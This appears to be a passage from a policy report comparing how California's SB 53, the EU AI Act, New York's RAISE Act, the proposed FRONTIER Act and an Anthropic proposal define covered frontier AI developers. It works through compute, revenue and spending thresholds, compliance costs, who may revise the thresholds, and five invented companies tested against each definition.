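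It isn't publicly known whether Safe Superintelligence has trained a model large enough to be covered by California's SB 53. If it has, the law puts it in the lower tier until the year after its revenue passes $500 million. Its founders said at the start that their first product would be a safe superintelligence and that they would do nothing else until then. If they kept to that plan, the company could build an extremely capable model before earning any revenue, and use it internally without publishing anything about it.

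Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 and released its first product, a fine-tuning service, that October. Three months of sales are unlikely to have brought its 2025 revenue above $500 million.

xAI shows how much can depend on ownership. It built the first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data, and Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that it expected about $500 million in revenue that year while spending about $1 billion a month. On its own sales, it would probably have been in the lower tier in 2025, had SB 53 been in force. But Elon Musk also controlled the social network X, whose annual revenue was well above $500 million, so the affiliate rule would probably have put xAI in the upper tier.

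Fast-growing companies also benefit from the delay in a calendar-year test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described its annualised revenue as growing from about $100 million to $1 billion during 2024. If growth was steady, its sales over the whole year, in millions of dollars, were about:

(1,000 − 100) / ln 10 ≈ 391

That is below the threshold, so the test would have left Anthropic in the lower tier throughout 2025. By mid-February 2026 its annualised revenue was $14 billion.

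Governments have reasonable grounds to regulate companies without sales more lightly. These companies depend on investors who may withdraw, and they have few or no customers for a faulty model to harm. California still requires them to report serious incidents. In its letter supporting SB 53, reprinted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Anthropic praised the exemptions for smaller companies, which it described as "less likely to develop powerful models". That is true of most small companies, but not of a laboratory that has raised $3 billion to build a powerful model.

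The case against exempting a laboratory with little revenue is stronger when it has raised a lot of capital. Such a laboratory can afford to write a safety framework, and some of the risks that frameworks address, such as theft of model weights and misuse inside the company, arise before a model has any customers. A test based on spending or capital raised would cover it. The FRONTIER Act's large tier would not, because it also has a revenue condition.

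### The dispute over start-ups

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. 24/7 Wall St. reproduced part of his post, dated 17 October 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson called the bill's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

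EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, arguing that rich laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

Sacks is right that a compute threshold by itself will cover many models that are far behind the best. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. But the same objection applies to a threshold of 10^26 about two years later, so it is an objection to any fixed threshold.

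Anthropic's published framework exempts developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue and less than $1 billion in annual spending. If the draft bill kept that test, a start-up with $30 million in sales and a modest research budget would be exempt however much compute it used. The test would still cover some young companies. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, was founded in 2022 and reported annualised revenue of $500 million by June 2025 and $1 billion that November. If it trained a model above the compute threshold, it would be covered within a few years of its founding, although it had already raised over $3 billion by November 2025.

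A size test also addresses much of the concern that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A cost of $5 million a year is 10% of revenue for a company with $50 million in sales, 1% at $500 million and 0.01% at $50 billion. Exempting companies below $500 million removes the heaviest of these burdens. A company that grows past the threshold still faces a sudden cost, which a legislature could soften by phasing in the duties.

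Critics also claim that rules written with the help of established companies protect those companies. Anthropic's letter to the committee on SB 53 lends this some support, because in it the company wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". A company that already does what a law requires pays little extra, while a newcomer has to build the same system from scratch. Established companies may also have more say over the technical standards that auditors later apply.

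The letter also gives a more public-spirited reason. Without a law, laboratories might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A rule that stops a careless newcomer from undercutting a careful company protects that company, but it also serves the purpose of a safety law. A duty that costs newcomers a great deal and makes nobody safer would be a better sign of protectionism, and publishing a safety framework doesn't fit that description very well.

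### What compliance might cost

Little evidence exists on the cost of complying with frontier AI laws. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports the claim that compliance costs put venture-funded start-ups out of business, but treats it as an allegation. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that high costs could keep out companies that build on other developers' models, or drive them from the market. It notes that about half of the new technology start-ups valued at over $1 billion in 2024 were AI companies. But most such companies don't train frontier models, so the state laws would not apply to them.

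In a study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system for high-risk AI, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Those figures concern a different part of the EU's rules. Testing a frontier model for weapons knowledge and protecting its weights from foreign governments would cost far more.

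*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compliance costs would be a small fraction of development costs, because only well-resourced organisations can reach the compute threshold. This is plausible at present. Suppose a company hires ten specialists at $400,000 each and pays outside evaluators $1 million. The $5 million total is 7% of a $70 million training run, and a smaller share of the whole research budget.

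But the argument depends on the threshold rising, as that paper intends. If the same training run costs $21 million in 2028, the $5 million would equal 24% of its cost. A fixed compute threshold therefore gradually weakens one of the main reasons for thinking it affordable. In California, a small company would avoid most of this cost because the lower tier requires so little, but the EU has no such tier for a small provider whose model has systemic risk.

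*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) predicts that most of the economic gains from AI will come from people using it, not from lower barriers to developing advanced models. If so, losing one potential frontier developer would do limited damage to the economy, although it could reduce competition and raise prices for users.

### How each law changes its numbers

The main instruments give the power to revise to different bodies.

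| Instrument | Who can change the thresholds | Direction | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down | When necessary |
| SB 53 (California) | The legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down | Yearly, first due by 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The legislature, after a report from the state's AI office | Up or down | Yearly, from January 2028 |
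| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | At least every two years |

The EU's AI Act directs the Commission to amend the compute threshold by delegated act when technical progress, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, makes this necessary. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each have three months to block a delegated act and can extend that by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the Act has no formula for updating the threshold automatically, and reports a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. The Commission had not changed the threshold by late July 2026.

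Earlier versions of California's SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but the legislature removed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The Department of Technology now only makes recommendations, though the committee expected that these could include criteria based on what models can do as well as new numerical thresholds.

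Under the statute, as quoted on the California Department of Technology's website, the department must consider whether each definition still fits its purpose. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" should apply to "well-resourced" developers. The department could therefore recommend defining large developers by spending or capital, which would cover a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence. It must also follow any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53.

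The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026. As of August, California's register of agency reports showed no report filed under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and none appears to be public as of early December.

These instructions are better suited to raising the threshold than to catching dangerous models that cost little to train. In a finding in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models that are behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". But the department's task is to keep the definitions aimed at the frontier, so its yearly report may give little warning of such models.

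The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official change the thresholds without a new law. Under the bill text on Representative Trahan's website, the Under Secretary should set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others. The Under Secretary must consider better algorithms, more efficient hardware, development costs and inflation. An increase can take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

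The Under Secretary can only raise the threshold. Inflation and cheaper chips are good reasons for an increase, and companies gain some certainty from knowing that no official can suddenly bring them under the law. But a fixed threshold can also become too high. If better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, the bill's criteria would justify a reduction that the Under Secretary has no power to make.

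### How long a newly covered company has

The laws also differ in how much time they give a company to prepare. Suppose a company already has a frontier model and first passes the relevant size threshold on 1 September 2027 or, in the EU case, its model passes 10^25 FLOP that day. Suppose also that the FRONTIER Act has been in force for over a year.

| Instrument | Status begins | Main deadline |
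| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 1 September 2027 | Notify the Commission by 15 September; other duties have no separate grace period |
| SB 53 (California) | 1 January 2028 | Framework due at once |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 1 January 2028 | Audit duty begins on 31 March 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | 1 October 2027 | Framework published and auditor hired by 30 December 2027 |

The EU's timetable is less harsh than it looks beside the others, because a provider should know long before September that its training run will pass the threshold. It may have to notify the Commission at that point. Revenue is harder to predict. In California the company in this example has four months to prepare, but one that passes $500 million on 30 December has two days. A fixed 90-day period to prepare, as in the federal bill, is fairer and hardly weakens the law.

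The federal bill sets the same deadline for hiring an auditor as for publishing the framework, so the first auditor may have only a short record of compliance to examine. Setting the audit deadline six months later would lengthen that record.

### Who should hold the power to revise

Legislatures have the best claim to decide which companies have legal duties, but they are slow. If California's department reports on 1 January 2027 and the legislature acts the same year, a new definition would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. The compute needed for a given ability could fall by a factor of three to sixty in that time, according to the estimates of algorithmic progress described earlier.

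An agency can act faster and can use confidential compute figures, but it may be under political pressure or too close to the companies it regulates. The FRONTIER Act sets no ceiling on threshold increases, and the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who makes them. Kumar and Manning's forecast has no model above 10^29 operations by the end of 2028, even at the top of its interval. Raising the threshold to that level would leave the bill with no companies to regulate, while it continued to override the main state duties. Such an increase would violate the bill's criteria, but the companies it released would have no reason to sue, and other people might struggle to show a court that it had harmed them directly.

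The EU's arrangement seems the best of the four, because the Commission can move the threshold in either direction and elected politicians can block a change. An American version could let an agency choose any figure between, say, 10^25 and 10^27, and require a new statute for anything outside that range. The agency would publish its reasons and the number of companies affected, take public comments, and give newly covered companies at least 90 days' notice. Lowering a threshold deserves longer notice than raising it, since it imposes duties on companies that hadn't planned for them. If a single dangerous model needs faster action, an authority could designate that model without changing the threshold.

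## Five invented developers tested against each definition

The same company can be a heavily regulated frontier developer under one definition and an ordinary business under another. Of the five invented companies below, Company A is a simple case, and the results for the other four depend on particular wording in the definitions.

| Invented developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Annual revenue | Annual AI spending |
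| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, a technology group | 5 × 10^26 | $100 billion | $40 billion |
| B, a laboratory with nothing to sell | 2 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion |
| C, whose model is strong at cyberattack | 6 × 10^24 | $200 million | $300 million |
| D, which modifies an open model | 5 × 10^24, added to 3 × 10^26 | $2 billion, none from AI | $50 million |
| E, a mid-sized AI firm | 3 × 10^25 | $600 million, all from AI | $800 million |

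Suppose these figures include affiliates and have stayed the same for three years, and all the spending counts under every definition. All five models are general-purpose. Every company has an office in California, and all except B offer their models in the EU. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal are not law, so their columns show what would happen if they were.

| | EU AI Act (systemic-risk duties) | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Executive Order 14409 |
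| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Covered | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer | Covered | Uncertain |
| B | Covered if it releases the model in the EU; otherwise uncertain | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Covered | Uncertain |
| C | Uncertain; depends mainly on designation | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Uncertain, but plausible |
| D | Probably not covered; uncertain | Probably not covered; uncertain | Probably not covered; uncertain | Not covered | Uncertain |
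| E | Covered unless it rebuts the presumption | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Uncertain |

A passes every published test. Anthropic's proposal counts only revenue from AI, but A's spending is enough on its own.

Every entry in the executive order's column is uncertain because the NSA's threshold for hacking ability is secret. The order is voluntary, and it fits B particularly badly because the Federal Register text counts the government's access period back from a planned release to trusted partners, and B may not plan any release.

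### B: "and" or "or"

B has trained a model using twice SB 53's compute threshold, so it is a frontier developer in California. It has no revenue, so it stays in the lower tier.

The FRONTIER Act gives the same result for a different reason. Over 36 months B spends $6 billion on AI, six times the minimum for the large tier, but the bill also requires more than $50 million in revenue. B would enter the large tier soon after its total sales passed $50 million, less than 1% of its AI spending.

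Changing the bill's "both" to "either" would put B in the large tier, along with every frontier developer with average sales of about $17 million a year, however little it spent. Deleting the revenue condition would be a better fix, because B would move into the large tier while a company with modest sales and modest spending would stay where it is.

The bill defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". B could argue that a model it uses only for its own research doesn't meet this definition. The argument is weak because the bill expressly deals with the risks of internal use, and Congress's power over commerce is broad.

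Anthropic's proposal covers a developer that meets either of its two size tests, so B qualifies through its $2 billion in spending. If the proposal required both, B would have no duties under it, because there is no lower tier.

If B offers a free chatbot in the EU, it has probably placed the model on the market, since the Act covers free supply in the course of a commercial activity. If B keeps the model to itself, the European Commission would treat it as on the market only if B used it for processes essential to a product or service for others, or for processes that affect people's rights in the EU, and a laboratory with no product might not use its model in either way.

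Whether B counts as a provider could also depend on its plans. Under the guidelines, companies that were training a model with systemic risk in August 2025, "with a view to placing the model on the market", are expected to notify the Commission. By the same reasoning, B should notify if it intends to release the model next year. If it has no such intention, it can fairly argue that it is not yet a provider.

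### C: below every compute threshold

C trained its model with 6% of the compute needed to meet the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, so neither would cover C, however good its model is at breaking into networks. Both define "catastrophic risk" as a risk from a frontier developer's frontier model, so a cyberattack by C's model could cause $2 billion in damage without legally being a catastrophic risk.

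At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price for compute, C's training run cost about $4 million, little more than 1% of its annual AI spending. C stays below the thresholds because it did not need more compute, so the thresholds are a poor guide to what it could afford.

Anthropic's proposal does not cover C, which falls below its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The proposal says that a capability threshold may make sense over time, as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls. Such a threshold already makes sense for C.

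The EU can cover C through designation. Article 51, as the European Commission publishes it, requires capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those of the most advanced models. The text doesn't specify whether a model has to match the leaders overall or only in one dangerous field, which matters for C because its model might equal the best at hacking but be two years behind in everything else.

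The Commission would have a reasonable case for designating C. The criteria in Annex XIII include benchmarks, autonomy and access to tools, and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes threats to public security. But the criteria also include parameters, data and compute, which would weigh against designation. Until the Commission decides, C has only the basic duties of any general-purpose provider.

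The compute threshold only creates a presumption, so if C's model really matches the leaders, C may already have the full duties without any designation. But C does not have to notify the Commission while it stays below the threshold, so it could have duties that neither it nor the Commission knows about.

The executive order fits C better than any other instrument because its benchmark measures hacking and does not depend on compute. But the unpublished framework reportedly requires state-of-the-art capabilities, which again raises the question of whether excelling at only one thing is enough. C might also avoid coverage by publishing its weights, since the framework reportedly exempts open models.

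### D: whose compute counts

D's finished model took 3.05 × 10^26 operations to train, but D performed fewer than 2% of them.

Under SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, D has a frontier model but is probably not a frontier developer, because its own 5 × 10^24 operations are a twentieth of the threshold.

The uncertainty comes from a cross-reference. The definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that would meet the "technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, and that definition includes the original run. A prosecutor could argue that the original run therefore counts for D too. Under this reading, anyone who fine-tuned such a model at home would be a frontier developer, and the words "the person has used" would have almost no effect. A court would probably reject it, but if D were a frontier developer at all, its $2 billion in sales would put it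 in the upper tier, because SB 53 counts revenue from any business.

The FRONTIER Act is less clear. The bill text on Representative Trahan's website covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, but it doesn't specify, as California's law does, that the person has used that computing power. The natural reading is still that D must have done the computing, though the drafters could remove the doubt by copying California's phrase. If the Act did cover D, the consequences would be smaller here, because D's AI spending over three years is only $150 million, which would keep it in the lowest tier despite its large revenue.

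Under the EU's one-third rule, D would become a provider only if it added more than 10^26 FLOP, and its 5 × 10^24 is far below that. This threshold applies only if D knows or can estimate how much compute went into the original model. Otherwise, the threshold falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. D exceeds that, so it would become the provider of a model with systemic risk and take on all the associated duties.

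The European Commission's *General FAQ* states the one-third rule but doesn't mention this fallback, so a company that read only the FAQ could reach the wrong conclusion. The law firm Slaughter and May includes the fallback in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

D should usually be able to avoid the fallback. It doesn't need an exact figure, only good evidence that the original model took at least 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, because D's addition is then no more than a third. An open model with 1 trillion active parameters passes that level after 2.5 trillion training tokens:

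6 × 10^12 × (2.5 × 10^12) = 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Leading models at the start of 2025 used about six times as many tokens. But the guidelines ask for estimates accurate to within 30%, and a minimum figure is not that precise, so a very strict official could still apply the fallback. That would be harsh for a company that spent about $3.5 million on compute.

Anthropic's proposal is clearer. It excludes D whether or not the original run counts, because D earns nothing from AI and spends far less than $1 billion on it. If D later built the model into its products, it would have to work out how much of its revenue was "AI-derived", a term the proposal doesn't define.

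### E: between the two compute thresholds

E's model is at three times the EU compute threshold but slightly under a third of the American one. Under the FRONTIER Act, E's three-year totals of $1.8 billion in revenue and $2.4 billion in spending would put it in the large tier, but the size test doesn't apply because E fails the compute test.

E could quite easily afford to cross the American threshold. The extra 7 × 10^25 operations would cost about $49 million at Heim and Koessler's price, or 6% of its annual AI spending. SB 53 would apply as soon as E started the training run, and E's revenue would put it in the upper tier.

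In the EU, E has to notify the Commission but may argue that its model is not among the most advanced. A used about seventeen times as much compute, which supports E's argument. But newer training methods could have made up for much of that difference, so benchmark results would matter more. E must still meet the full duties while the Commission considers its arguments.

Anthropic's proposal covers E because of E's revenue. E's spending is below $1 billion, so E would be exempt if the proposal required developers to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds. Unlike the EU's rules, the proposal gives E no way to show that its model is well behind the best models.

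### Which errors matter most

Suppose the law aims to cover companies whose models could cause very serious harm. It should then cover A and B because of the scale of their training, and C because of what its model can do. It should not cover D, as long as D's changes add no danger. E could reasonably be included or excluded.

On that basis, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are mainly under-inclusive. They miss C completely and require too little of B. The EU's Act can miss C until someone notices it, and can miss B while B keeps its model internal. It may be over-inclusive for E. The executive order could cover C, but it would miss B if B's model were poor at hacking, no matter how dangerous it was in biology.

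Anthropic's proposal clearly errs only once, by omitting C, but five companies are a small sample. It would not cover a sixth company with a model trained using 2 × 10^26 operations, $400 million in revenue and $900 million in spending. SB 53 would put that company in its lower tier, and the FRONTIER Act would put it in the large tier.

### Combining the tests

A law can fairly easily cover B and spare D. It would count only the compute a developer has used itself and apply its heavier duties to any company above 10^26 that passes either a revenue test or a spending test.

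It is harder to write a definition that covers C but not D. C used 6 × 10^24 operations and D used 5 × 10^24, so no sensible compute threshold separates them. A revenue test would cover D before C, because D earns ten times as much. Bommasani and colleagues describe useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure, but in this case officials would learn almost nothing about the danger from what is easy to measure.

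A definition therefore needs a capability trigger to cover C. The definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, covers models and systems no more than a year behind the best on general benchmarks, which could leave out C. But the paper also suggests that a regime could set one threshold for general capability and others for specific risks, any one of which would be enough. C would then be covered for its hacking ability alone.

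But a trigger based only on the finished model could also cover D. The open model that D started from took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and may already be good at hacking. D's model would inherit that ability even if D had only taught it to read insurance claims. The trigger should therefore depend on what the developer has added, which testers can measure by running the same tests on the model before and after the changes. They should compare what each version will actually do for a user, so that a company can't strip out the safeguards and claim that it added nothing.

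| Test | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own compute above 10^26, and revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Own compute above 10^26, and either revenue above $500 million or AI spending above $1 billion | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dangerous ability in the finished model | If found | If found | Yes | If inherited or added | If found |
| Either the second test, or dangerous ability that the developer added | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it adds danger | If found |

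The combination in the last row covers B and C but not D. For a model trained from scratch, all of its ability counts as added. Whether the combination covers E depends on E's test results, which seems fairer than making it depend on whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26.

Lawmakers still have to decide who must run the tests. If every developer that uses more than 10^24 FLOP must test, that includes D, although D has no further duties if it passes. The law could exempt D by also limiting the requirement to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on AI, as C does and D does not. The exemption would not be worthwhile, because a short set of automated tests is a small burden for D. C's training run cost only about $4 million, so under the exemption a company with D's budget could build the same model and never have to test it.
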